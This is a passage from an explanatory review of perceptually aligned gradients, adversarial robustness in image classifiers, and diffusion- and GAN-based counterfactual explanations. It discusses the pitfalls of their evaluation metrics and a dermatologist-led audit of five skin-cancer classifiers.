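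Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random changes, a classifier is insensitive to unrealistic changes exactly when its gradient lies along the realistic ones. In the example, the part of f's gradient perpendicular to the realistic changes accounts for 94% of the gradient's squared length, and noise in the perpendicular directions accounts for 94% of f's average squared response to noise. Both figures are zero for g.

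They add a refinement for real photographs. Moving a cloud behind a dog gives another realistic picture, but it doesn't affect whether the animal is a dog or a cat. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies only along changes that are both realistic and relevant to the class. They hypothesise, but don't prove, that people find gradients recognisable exactly when the gradients have this property.

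To test the explanation, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at increasing strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, to estimate which changes to an image are realistic. Networks with little or no robust training responded more to random unrealistic changes than to realistic ones. As training strength increased, the response to unrealistic changes fell while the response to realistic ones stayed about the same. Beyond some strength, the response to realistic changes fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like those of a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images, at an intermediate strength, and the resemblance weakened when training was stronger.

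Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training has this effect on deep networks. They also measured resemblance with a neural network rather than with human viewers. Still, the account fits both adversarial training and smoothing, and it correctly predicts that accuracy falls once a classifier also resists realistic changes.

### Does a recognisable gradient make a classifier robust?

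Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether a network with recognisable gradients is also robust. They trained networks to have such gradients without showing them any perturbed images, by adding a term to the loss that penalises the angle between the network's gradient for each class and a reference direction for that class. The crudest reference pointed from the training image towards one arbitrary image of the class. They got the best one from a diffusion model, by taking the direction that makes a picture more like the class and subtracting the direction that makes it more like images in general.

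They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | L2 budget 0.5 | L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients aligned with one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients aligned with a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
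| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Aligning the gradients made the classifier substantially more robust, and a heavier penalty made the changes more recognisable and increased robustness further. Ordinary accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, more than it did with adversarial training. The result doesn't show that every classifier with recognisable gradients is robust, because the penalty may also have smoothed the network in other ways. A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an image, whereas robustness requires the classifier's answer to stay the same for every change within the budget. For a linear classifier like g, the gradient at an image also describes the rest of the budget, but a deep network's gradient can change within a short distance.

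Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, had already found that a classifier's gradients can follow the contents of a picture even when the classifier is not highly robust to attack. They trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 with L∞ budgets as small as one level. Even at that budget, the gradients followed the picture, and a large perturbation often turned a cat into a dog or a truck into a car. The table shows how well the same networks resisted attack.

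| Training budget | Unaltered images | Attack budget 4/255 | Attack budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

A viewer who saw only the gradients could easily think the second network was robust, although an attack at 8/255 fools it on about 95% of images. Recognisable gradients do indicate some robustness, since this network is more robust than an ordinary one, but they appear at a low level of robustness and are a poor guide to how much more a network has. Training with a tiny budget did not reduce ordinary accuracy here, so it is a good option for someone who wants legible counterfactuals and doesn't need to defend against attacks.

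### The dispute over "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) based their case for a defence partly on how perturbations against it look. Their classifier receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. Their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" was that a model whose adversarial perturbations typically look meaningful to people will also be robust. Perturbations against their classifier did look meaningful, and a search that started from nothing produced recognisable pictures of the target class. Without any adversarial training, the classifier also had robust accuracies under AutoAttack that were at or near the best on record.

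In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the classifier from the published code and first obtained similar figures with AutoAttack. They then designed a stronger test specifically for this defence. All figures below are for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Source | Classifier | Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
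| Fort and Lakshminarayanan | Best version without adversarial training | AutoAttack | 72% | 48% |
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan | Best version with adversarial training | AutoAttack | 78% | 51% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Retrained from published code | AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Retrained from published code | Stronger test | 11% | 14% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, which cover the same classifiers. Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger or adversarially trained versions because these had not been released. Adversarial training might well have given those versions more real robustness, but their high published figures come from the test that failed here.

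The earlier test failed because of gradient masking. The defence's random noise and its way of combining layers made the loss so jagged that the local gradient was a poor guide to nearby adversarial images, so AutoAttack often missed them. Zhang and colleagues also made a mistake in the first version of their evaluation, where a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. After Fort found the bug, they corrected the evaluation, saving the altered images to disk and checking them with a separate program. This is similar to the precaution recommended earlier for published pictures.

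Object-like pictures do not rule out gradient masking, though they had seemed to. A search that produces a picture of a cat is evidently following a useful gradient, but the search that produced recognisable pictures had no limit on the size of the change, while the accuracies concern changes of at most 8 levels. A gradient can guide a search well over long distances but badly over short ones. When Zhang and colleagues amplified the small perturbations that fooled the classifier, some looked meaningful, including one that changed the label from "sea" to "apple", and others did not. They note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients but low robustness.

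### Vision transformers and image-text models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, often ResNets, on small pictures. Ganz and colleagues also trained small vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10. A transformer with gradients aligned to a diffusion model labelled 85.75% of unaltered images correctly and 61.02% under the L2 attack. Ordinary training gave 80.51% and 0.87%, and adversarial training with L2 perturbations gave 72.81% and 42.99%. The changes were also less recognisable for the adversarially trained transformer than for the aligned one. The link between gradients and robustness seems to extend to this architecture, but transformers in current systems are far larger and learn from far more data, so the figures may not apply to them.

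Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained recognisable pictures from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, without training it to resist anything. They built the perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions, which favours smoother patterns. In the earlier example of speckle, four neighbouring pixels had weights of +3, −2, +2 and −1. An ordinary gradient step changes the pixels in those proportions, which gives speckle. A search that uses several resolutions can also adjust one coarse value that moves all four pixels together. The gradient for that value is +2, the sum of the weights, so the combined step changes the pixels in the proportions +5, 0, +4 and +1, and none of them moves in the opposite direction to the others. The model is the same in both cases, so the smoother pattern comes entirely from the search.

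A recognisable picture from CLIP is therefore no evidence that CLIP is robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used such perturbations to mislead other large image-text models.

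## How are realistic counterfactual images made, and how much comes from the generator?

Following a classifier's gradient usually gives readable changes only if the classifier is somewhat robust, and robust classifiers tend to be less accurate. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) compared several ImageNet classifiers, including a robust one that labels 57.9% of photographs correctly and ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network that labels 87.8% correctly. Explaining the robust network wouldn't explain ConvNeXt, so many researchers leave the classifier as it is and add a generator, a second model that produces realistic images, to keep the search from producing static.

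The two-pixel example from the previous section shows why this works. There, both pixels are equally bright in every realistic picture, and static easily fools the classifier f, whose score is 5x₁ − 3x₂ − 1. Suppose a perfect generator replaces any picture with the nearest realistic one by setting both pixels to their average, m. The score from f is then 5m − 3m − 1 = 2m − 1, which equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. That is the formula of g, the classifier whose altered pictures looked like real pictures of night. The nearest picture to (0.8, 0.8) on the border is now (0.5, 0.5), a plain grey, even though f is unchanged.

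This also shows the main problem with generators, which is that they make the altered picture readable by discarding part of what the model responds to. Faint static fools f but not g, yet with the generator in front, f and g have exactly the same counterfactuals.

### GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z, known as a latent code, into an image. The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

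average of log D(x) over real photographs + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

To make a counterfactual, a program can find a latent code that reproduces the original photograph and then adjust the code, instead of the pixels, until the classifier's answer changes. But the reproduction may already differ from the photograph. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, tried a GAN-based method called C3LT on portraits, and found that it opened and closed mouths correctly but did not always preserve the person's identity. (Invertible networks, which a later section covers, convert an image to a code and back without loss.)

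To train a diffusion model, a program mixes each photograph x₀ with random noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

As the step number t increases, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At ᾱ_t = 0.9, the mixture contains the photograph at 95% strength and the noise at 32%. Near 0, the mixture is almost pure noise. A network learns to estimate the noise in such mixtures. A program creates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. It creates a counterfactual by starting from a partly noised photograph, so the rough layout survives while the diffusion model redraws the finer detail.

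### An attack through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, run an adversarial attack through a diffusion model. They call the method ACE, and its objective is:

minimise over x′: L(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

F adds a little noise to the candidate picture x′ and uses the diffusion model to remove it. The first term is the examined classifier's loss for the target class y′, computed on the cleaned picture. The second is the L1 or L2 distance from the original photograph x, weighted by λ. This is the optimisation problem from the first section with a cleaning step in front of the classifier. The cleaning usually removes fine static, so adding static does little to lower the loss, and the search has to find changes that the cleaning leaves in place, such as a raised corner of the mouth.

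The method has five steps:

1. It lightly noises the current picture and cleans it. For small portraits, this takes 5 steps of a 50-step schedule.
2. It runs the classifier on the cleaned picture and computes the gradient with respect to the picture before cleaning, which requires tracing the gradient back through every denoising step.
3. It changes the picture by a gradient-sign step and starts again, for 50 rounds.
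4. It compares the result with the original photograph and makes a mask of the regions that changed most, slightly enlarged.
5. It noises the result once more and denoises it. At each denoising step, it replaces everything outside the mask with an equally noisy version of the original.

The last two steps are needed because the search ran the classifier only on cleaned pictures, so the picture itself can still contain artefacts. Cleaning can also change a person's hairstyle when the target is a smile. After the fifth step, the picture is identical to the original outside the mask.

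On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, ACE changed a classifier's prediction about smiling for 99.86% of the images. When Jeanneret and colleagues replaced the shortened denoising schedule with the full one in a version without the mask, the rate fell from 99.97% to 93.37%. They expected a drop because the search had used the shortened schedule. The drop means that some of the successful changes depended on details of the denoising procedure as well as on the classifier. ACE succeeded less often on ImageNet photographs. With the L1 distance, it succeeded on 47% of images for one pair of classes, zebras and sorrel horses.

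### Steering the denoising

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, apply the classifier's gradient while the diffusion model is removing noise. Their method, DVCE, noises the photograph up to step 100 of 200. It then denoises it, adding a shift at each step:

shift = 0.1 · (class direction) − 0.15 · (distance direction)

The class direction is the gradient that makes the target class more probable. The distance direction is the gradient of the L1 distance from the original photograph, so subtracting it moves the picture back towards that photograph. The program scales both to a length of 1, which lets Augustin and colleagues use the same two weights for every photograph and classifier. The diffusion model supplies the rest of each denoising step, which keeps the picture realistic.

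Ordinary classifiers have not been trained on noisy pictures and may give useless gradients for them. At each step, the program therefore subtracts the estimated noise and gives the classifier an estimate of the finished picture. When Väth and colleagues left out the noise subtraction, the share of images made with ConvNeXt that reached the target class fell from 95% to 37%.

Even with these measures, an ordinary classifier produced very small changes that resembled adversarial perturbations, so Augustin and colleagues added a robust classifier as a helper. They use the helper's gradient, but if it is more than 30 degrees from the examined classifier's gradient, they first rotate it to exactly 30 degrees. They call this a cone projection because the permitted directions form a cone around the examined classifier's gradient.

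The two-pixel classifiers illustrate the calculation, with f as the examined classifier and g as the helper. All directions in the table point towards "night" and have length 1.

| Direction | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From f | −0.86 | +0.51 |
| From g, 76 degrees away | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| After the cone projection | −1.00 | +0.02 |

Following f's gradient alone would darken one pixel and brighten the other. After the projection, the step darkens the first pixel and hardly changes the second, which is closer to a realistic picture of night. The step still raises f's output for "night" at 87% of the fastest possible rate, because it is 30 degrees away from the gradient and the cosine of 30 degrees is about 0.87.

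The helper can have a large influence on the picture. Even if its gradient is at right angles to the examined classifier's, the projected direction has a component of 0.5 along the helper's gradient. The diffusion model may then suppress much of the examined classifier's contribution because it is unrealistic, and keep the helper's. A convincing tiger stripe in the final image could therefore come mostly from the helper, not from the classifier being explained.

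### How researchers score the results

Papers on these methods report mostly the same measures. The table describes the usual ones and, for each, gives a way a method can score well without explaining the classifier.

| Measure | Usual calculation | How to score well without explaining anything |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of altered images that the examined classifier assigns to the target class | Add faint static |
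| Closeness | Pixel distance from the original, or LPIPS, which compares the two images' activations in another network | Change almost nothing |
| Sparsity | Number of attributes, such as a beard or glasses, that differ according to another network | Change one attribute that the classifier ignores |
| Realism | Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between altered and real images | Leave most of each photograph untouched |
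| Diversity | Average LPIPS between several counterfactuals for one photograph | Vary the background |

FID is especially easy to misread. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that most pixels in a counterfactual are copied from the original, so comparing counterfactuals with their originals gives a misleadingly low FID. They instead split the dataset in two, alter one half and compare it with the other. On high-resolution portraits, this raised ACE's FID for the smile task from 3.21 to 20.2. For age, the L2 version of ACE had a lower (better) FID than DiME, an earlier diffusion method by the same researchers, at 16.4 against 18.7. On the split measure, ACE's score was slightly worse, at 28.2 against 27.8.

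People may also judge realism differently from FID. Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with two other methods on a robust classifier, without the helper. DVCE had the best FID, at 17.6, and a method adapted from the image editor Blended Diffusion had the worst, at 27.9. But 20 people who judged the images called 52.2% of the Blended Diffusion images realistic and 34.7% of DVCE's. Augustin and colleagues explain that participants could call an image realistic whether or not it showed the target class. Participants saw meaningful changes in 62.0% of DVCE's images and 38.7% of Blended Diffusion's.

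A method can score best on closeness and realism and still fail. When Chowdhury and colleagues compared six methods on handwritten digits, REVISE had the smallest pixel distance and the lowest FID, but the classifier assigned only 2% of REVISE's images to the target class.

The diversity score has a similar weakness. DiME scored 0.213 and ACE 0.110, but Jeanneret and colleagues attribute part of DiME's lead to changes in regions that should have stayed the same, such as the background. A person who looks at several of these images may think the classifier has several reasons for its answer when the generator has only changed the background.

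A method could do well on all five measures without using the classifier. For example, a program could paint a small, convincing smile on any serious face, varying the shape of the lips each time. Any reasonable smile classifier would change its answer, so the flip rate would be high, and the pictures would be close, sparse, realistic and diverse. But the program would paint the same smiles for a classifier that relies on teeth as for one that relies on cheeks, so the pictures would be plausible but have no fidelity to the classifier being examined.

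### What a generator leaves out and what it adds

A less extreme generator can distort the explanation in two ways. Suppose an invented classifier labels a face "old" when this score is positive:

3 × wrinkles + 2 × grain − 2

Both features run from 0 to 1. Grain is a faint texture left by old cameras. A young face with neither feature scores −2. The generator cannot draw grain because it removes grain as noise. It also tends to draw grey hair with wrinkles, since the two usually occur together in its training photographs. When the search adds wrinkles, the generator also adds grey hair, and the score rises to 1.

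The classifier uses wrinkles and grain, but the picture shows wrinkles and grey hair. A viewer would conclude that the classifier uses grey hair, which has no effect on its output, and would miss the grain. The picture looks entirely natural, so the viewer has no reason to suspect either mistake.

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider unwanted changes the main fault of earlier methods. When they used the earlier method ACE to turn young faces old, some women acquired dark patches on their chins. They attribute the patches to the correlation between beards and age among men. Their method, CECAS, separates the classifier's internal features into causal factors, which determine the label, and spurious factors, which are only correlated with it. They train a small auxiliary classifier to predict the label from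 the spurious factors alone, and penalise any change to the image that alters the auxiliary classifier's prediction.

CECAS changed the smile answer for 97.85% of high-resolution portraits, compared with 77.5% for ACE. Its LPIPS distance was also slightly lower (0.0331 against 0.0353). The comparison may be unfair to ACE, since Jeanneret and colleagues report a success rate of at least 95% with their own settings.

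The penalty can also remove evidence of faults that an auditor wants to find. The patches on the chin may have come from the generator, but the classifier might also treat a dark chin as a sign of age. If so, the patches are useful evidence of a fault, and a method that prevents them makes the classifier look better than it is. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the examined model may use spurious factors, but think that changing them rarely gives a meaningful explanation. When they strengthened the penalty, the flip rate fell steadily, and they concluded that many of the earlier successes had relied on spurious shortcuts. That decline is more informative to an auditor than the improved pictures.

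### Working from the classifier's own features

Chowdhury and colleagues object that most methods search in the feature space of a separate generator. Their method, Mirror-CFE, works instead in the last hidden layer of the classifier being examined. Each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's features, so the border between two classes is flat there, even if it is curved in pixel space. The method moves the photograph's features straight towards the border and past it to the mirror point, where the two classes have swapped scores. If the original class leads by 4 logits at the start, its lead is 0 at the border and −4 at the mirror point. A generator trained with a GAN loss then produces an image for each position along the path.

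This ties the path to the classifier's decision, but a generator still has to produce the images. The classifier's last layer doesn't retain enough detail for sharp high-resolution images, so the generator also receives information from earlier layers. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how closely the features of the generated images matched the intended ones, but only for their own method, so this doesn't show that Mirror-CFE is more faithful than other methods.

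They also found that a generator can learn to hide adversarial noise. When they trained their generator with a simple penalty for moving away from the original, it produced pictures that still looked like the original class but had imperceptible changes that made the model assign the target label. They replaced the penalty with one that makes distances between pictures roughly follow distances between the pictures' features.

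To check for remaining adversarial noise, Chowdhury and colleagues blurred each counterfactual and ran the classifier again. On handwritten digits, 99% of the first counterfactuals beyond the border kept the target label after blurring, compared with 79% for C3LT. But the test is not reliable, because 99% also kept the label on pictures of clothing, where they describe most of the examples they display at that stage as adversarial. Blurring removes fine grain, but the frequency studies discussed earlier found that perturbations can also lie in broader patterns.

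### Undoing one change at a time

A better check is to undo the counterfactual's changes one at a time. With the invented classifier of old faces, restoring only the person's original hair colour leaves the score at 1, while removing only the wrinkles returns it to −2. So the wrinkles changed the answer and the grey hair did not. This test can't reveal the effect of the grain, because the generator never drew it.

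Undoing changes one at a time can mislead when either change alone would be enough to change the model's decision. If the score were 3 × wrinkles + 3 × grey hair − 2, the counterfactual would score 4, and removing either feature would leave it at 1, which is still positive, so a viewer might conclude that neither mattered. Adding each change separately to the original photograph avoids this mistake, because each alone raises the score from −2 to 1.

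ACE's mask allows a crude version of the test. Without the mask, ACE changed the smile answer for 99.97% of portraits. Restoring everything outside the mask lowered this only to 99.86%, and the average number of changed attributes fell from 3.43 to 2.94. So the changes outside the mask were almost never necessary to change the answer. The comparison is imperfect as an undo test because the same step also redraws the area inside the mask. It also doesn't show which changes inside the mask mattered.

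Researchers can sometimes make the change without a generator. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many counterfactuals from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed one person with and without a frown in the same setting, and the classifier's answer changed. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of smiling. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up made it more confident. These tests are very small, but the generator can't have influenced their results.

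### Swapping the classifier

If the pictures come from the classifier, replacing it while keeping the generator should change them. Väth and colleagues tested this with DVCE and seven classifiers, one of them untrained, with random weights. For each classifier, they altered 300 photographs towards a similar class, such as cheetahs towards leopards. The untrained classifier has learned nothing about leopards, so its gradient should not turn a cheetah into one.

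They used the other trained classifiers to check what the altered images showed. For each examined network, the table gives the share of images it assigned to the target class, followed by the lowest and highest shares among the other classifiers. The figures without the cone projection are calculated from the reported differences.

| Examined network | Its own answers, with cone | Judges, with cone | Its own answers, without cone | Judges, without cone |
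|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin, a vision transformer | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| AlexNet, an older network | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| Untrained network | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

With the cone projection, the judges assigned 14% to 23% of the untrained network's images to the target class. Without it, that share fell almost to zero, so the leopards had come from the robust helper. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any image that the examined classifier doesn't assign to the target class. That would remove every image made with the untrained network, but it wouldn't show how much the helper contributed to ConvNeXt's successful images.

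The untrained network's images were also nearly as far from the originals as ConvNeXt's, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.26 compared with 0.29. These distances aren't additive, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give ConvNeXt's share of the change. But a change of roughly that size evidently needs no knowledge of the classes, so the visible differences may not all reflect what ConvNeXt has learned.

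The same caution applies when different classifiers produce similar pictures. Augustin and colleagues edited a picture of a mosque into a stupa and into a church for three ordinary classifiers. Mainly the roofs and towers changed, and the researchers suggested that all three classifiers treat these as the most prominent features. They may be right, but all three sets of pictures were made with the same diffusion model and the same robust helper model, and either could have favoured changes to roofs and towers.

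### Counterfactual, adversarial or failed

Väth and colleagues also used the judges to apply Freiesleben's criterion without human viewers. An image is a counterfactual if both the examined classifier and the judge assign it to the target class. It is adversarial if only the examined classifier does, and a failure if the examined classifier does not.

By this standard, many of DVCE's outputs for ordinary classifiers are adversarial even with the helper. ConvNeXt assigned 95% of the images made for it to the target class. The judge that agreed most often assigned 54%, so at least 41% of the images were adversarial by that judge's labels. Väth and colleagues infer that most of the classifiers rely on features that don't determine what an image shows, which users should know, and they don't consider the adversarial images a fault of the method. But some of the changes may exploit quirks of one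 network, as Nakkiran's perturbations did, and be little evidence of how it labels ordinary photographs.

Väth and colleagues concede that other networks are an imperfect substitute for people. Without the cone projection, Swin assigned 20% of ConvNeXt's images to the target class, while the robust network assigned only 1%. Ordinary classifiers can share non-robust features, so Swin may have responded to patterns that no person would notice.

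The results also depend on the target. When Väth and colleagues chose less similar targets, including changes from animals to food, Swin's own rate fell from 90% to 55%, and the judges accepted far fewer images.

### Data with a known answer

All of these tests compare one model or picture with another. With constructed data, researchers know in advance which feature the classifier has learned and can check whether the counterfactual changes it. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) does this with three datasets. In the simplest, each picture shows a square on a plain background. The square's brightness determines the label, but the classifier learns to use the background because its brightness is correlated with the label in training and it takes up more of the picture. In the second, portraits have a small copyright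 tag in one corner that is correlated with smiling. In the third, all the malignant tissue samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

Bender and colleagues argue that earlier methods concentrate too much on image quality and small changes. They value a crude picture that correctly shows what the classifier uses over a beautiful one that doesn't. They also point out that a realistic change can still be adversarial, because it may exploit a local irregularity in the classifier that doesn't reflect its general behaviour.

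The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) first trains a copy of the classifier to reproduce its outputs more smoothly. It then edits the image by following the copy's gradient through a diffusion model, and stops when the original classifier's answer changes. After every step it restores the regions that didn't need to change, whereas ACE does this only at the end. To make a second counterfactual for the same photograph, SCE blocks the changes it made in the first, so the second has to change the classifier's answer in a different way.

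They measured fidelity in two ways. The first is the share of successful changes that also change the answer of a separately trained copy of the classifier. The second is how often the counterfactual changes the dominant feature, as a percentage of how often that feature really dominates, so it can exceed 100%. They also simulated a user who knows the right answers and uses the counterfactuals to correct the training data. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removes. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on data without the false correlation, the gain is 50%.

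| Data | Method | Flip rate | Also flips the copy | Changes dominant feature | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Squares | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Squares | SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |
| Tagged portraits | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Tagged portraits | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| Tagged portraits | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 69.6% |
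| Tissue samples | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| Tissue samples | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 2.1% | −3.8% |
| Tissue samples | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 64.8% | 22.0% |

A high flip rate does not guarantee useful counterfactuals. On the tissue samples, DiME changed the classifier's answer for 93% of them but hardly ever changed the dominant feature, and retraining with its images made the classifier slightly worse. SCE changed the answer for only 53%, but its images were more useful for correcting the classifier.

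The test with the copy has two weaknesses. SCE searches on one trained copy and the test uses another, which may favour SCE over methods that search on the original. Also, a change that works only on the original is still a fact about the original, even if it is a quirk, so an explanation can fail this test and still describe the original correctly. The dominant-feature rate and the gain don't have these problems, and SCE had the best gain on every dataset with a planted correlation.

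SCE's advantage varies, however. On ordinary portraits without the tag, ACE changed the smile answer more often than SCE (99.0% against 81.0%), and its changes worked on the copy more often (98.0% against 92.6%). When Bender and colleagues replaced the small convolutional network with a vision transformer on the tagged portraits, SCE's flip rate fell to 66.5% and its gain to 30.9%, though its gain was still the highest of the methods they tested.

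## Have counterfactual images exposed faults in real classifiers?

The researchers who made the squares and tagged portraits planted the false correlations themselves, so they knew what a good counterfactual should show. Others have used counterfactual images to look for unknown faults in classifiers built for practical use, including two smartphone apps for checking skin lesions. They have found several likely faults but tested only a few directly. Most of the successful repairs come from experiments where the researchers already knew the fault.

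Such work can involve three steps. First, a counterfactual suggests that a classifier uses some feature, such as the tint of a photograph. Second, an intervention confirms this if changing only that feature, ideally without the generator that produced the counterfactual, changes the output. Jeanneret and colleagues, for example, intervened by photographing one person with and without a frown. Third, a repair makes the classifier rely less on the feature and improves its accuracy on images where the feature is misleading.

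### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that separate malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. Some were trained on clinical images, taken with an ordinary camera, and others on dermoscopic images, taken through an instrument that magnifies the lesion and shows deeper layers of skin.

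| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier | Clinical and dermoscopic |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version has approval for use in Europe | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Unpublished |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller, retrained version of a competition winner | Dermoscopic, light skin only |

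They narrowed the task to telling melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from lesions that resemble it, such as ordinary moles. For the audit they used 20,260 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive and 889 clinical images from the Fitzpatrick17k collection. Before anyone looked at a counterfactual, they also measured accuracy on 282 images that none of the classifiers had seen in training, and no classifier performed satisfactorily.

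DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate generator for each combination of classifier and image set, ten in all. Training each one took between a week and a month on one graphics card. The generator receives a photograph and a target range for the classifier's output, such as 0.9 to 1 for "almost certainly malignant". Training rewards it for producing a picture that looks real, for moving the classifier's output into the target range, and for being able to turn the altered picture back into something close to the original.

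DeGrave and colleagues based their image generator on an earlier method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, but changed how realism is judged during training. The earlier method compares each generated picture with real images that receive the same classifier output. If images rated malignant happened to contain more rulers, which doctors hold beside a lesion to measure it, the generator would learn to draw rulers in its "malignant" pictures even if the classifier ignored them. DeGrave and colleagues compare the generated pictures with real images of every kind, so the generator is no longer rewarded for adding rulers to those pictures.

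The researchers conclude that any feature that differs between their counterfactuals matters to the classifier. That conclusion is probably too strong, because a generator can still draw two features together when they usually occur together, as with the wrinkles and grey hair in the earlier example. The researchers acknowledge that their own generators may mix up skin tone and lighting. They retrained some generators from scratch and the same attributes changed again, so the results don't depend on a single training run.

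### What the dermatologists compared

The dermatologists compared two altered versions of the same photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant, rather than an altered image and its original. If a generator makes all skin slightly too smooth, for instance, both versions are too smooth, so the flaw does not show up as a difference between them.

The classifier had to give both versions of a photograph the intended answer, and two board-certified dermatologists rejected any with visible artefacts. DeGrave and colleagues kept only the 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs that passed for all five classifiers, which gave 960 pairs, one per photograph for each classifier. Using the same photographs for every classifier makes the classifiers easier to compare, but it leaves out photographs on which even one generator failed.

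The same two dermatologists then annotated the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image the classifier had called malignant. They first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then listed the differences. For the first 100 pairs, each described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new ones, so the audit was not limited to faults that somebody had already thought of.

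### Lesions, surrounding skin and tint

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. They also recorded many differences outside the lesion.

| Attribute | Which way it moved the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
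| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Yes |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Not in established guidelines |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant in clinical ones | No literature found |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | No literature found |
| Darker surrounding skin, in clinical images | Towards malignant | No literature found |

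Some features outside the lesion may carry medical information. Brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body the lesion is. DeGrave and colleagues consider it almost certainly undesirable for a classifier to depend on lighting or colour balance, because these vary with the camera and the room.

The darker surrounding skin may be the most serious finding. It was the second most frequent difference in the clinical images, and it was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on light skin. The darkening sometimes covered only the edge of the lesion or an area in shadow, and sometimes all the skin. The counterfactuals can't show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone or to lighting. If they respond to skin tone, they will tend to rate lesions on dark skin as more malignant. If they respond to lighting,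 people with dark skin may still be affected more, because camera makers have often tuned their cameras for light skin.

The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers about which image in a pair looked more malignant. DeGrave and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less agreement than chance. ModelDerm had a negative kappa on dermoscopic images, a kind it had never trained on, and treated darker lesions in them as less dangerous. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both sets of images, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with experts about altered images is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

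### Changing the tint directly

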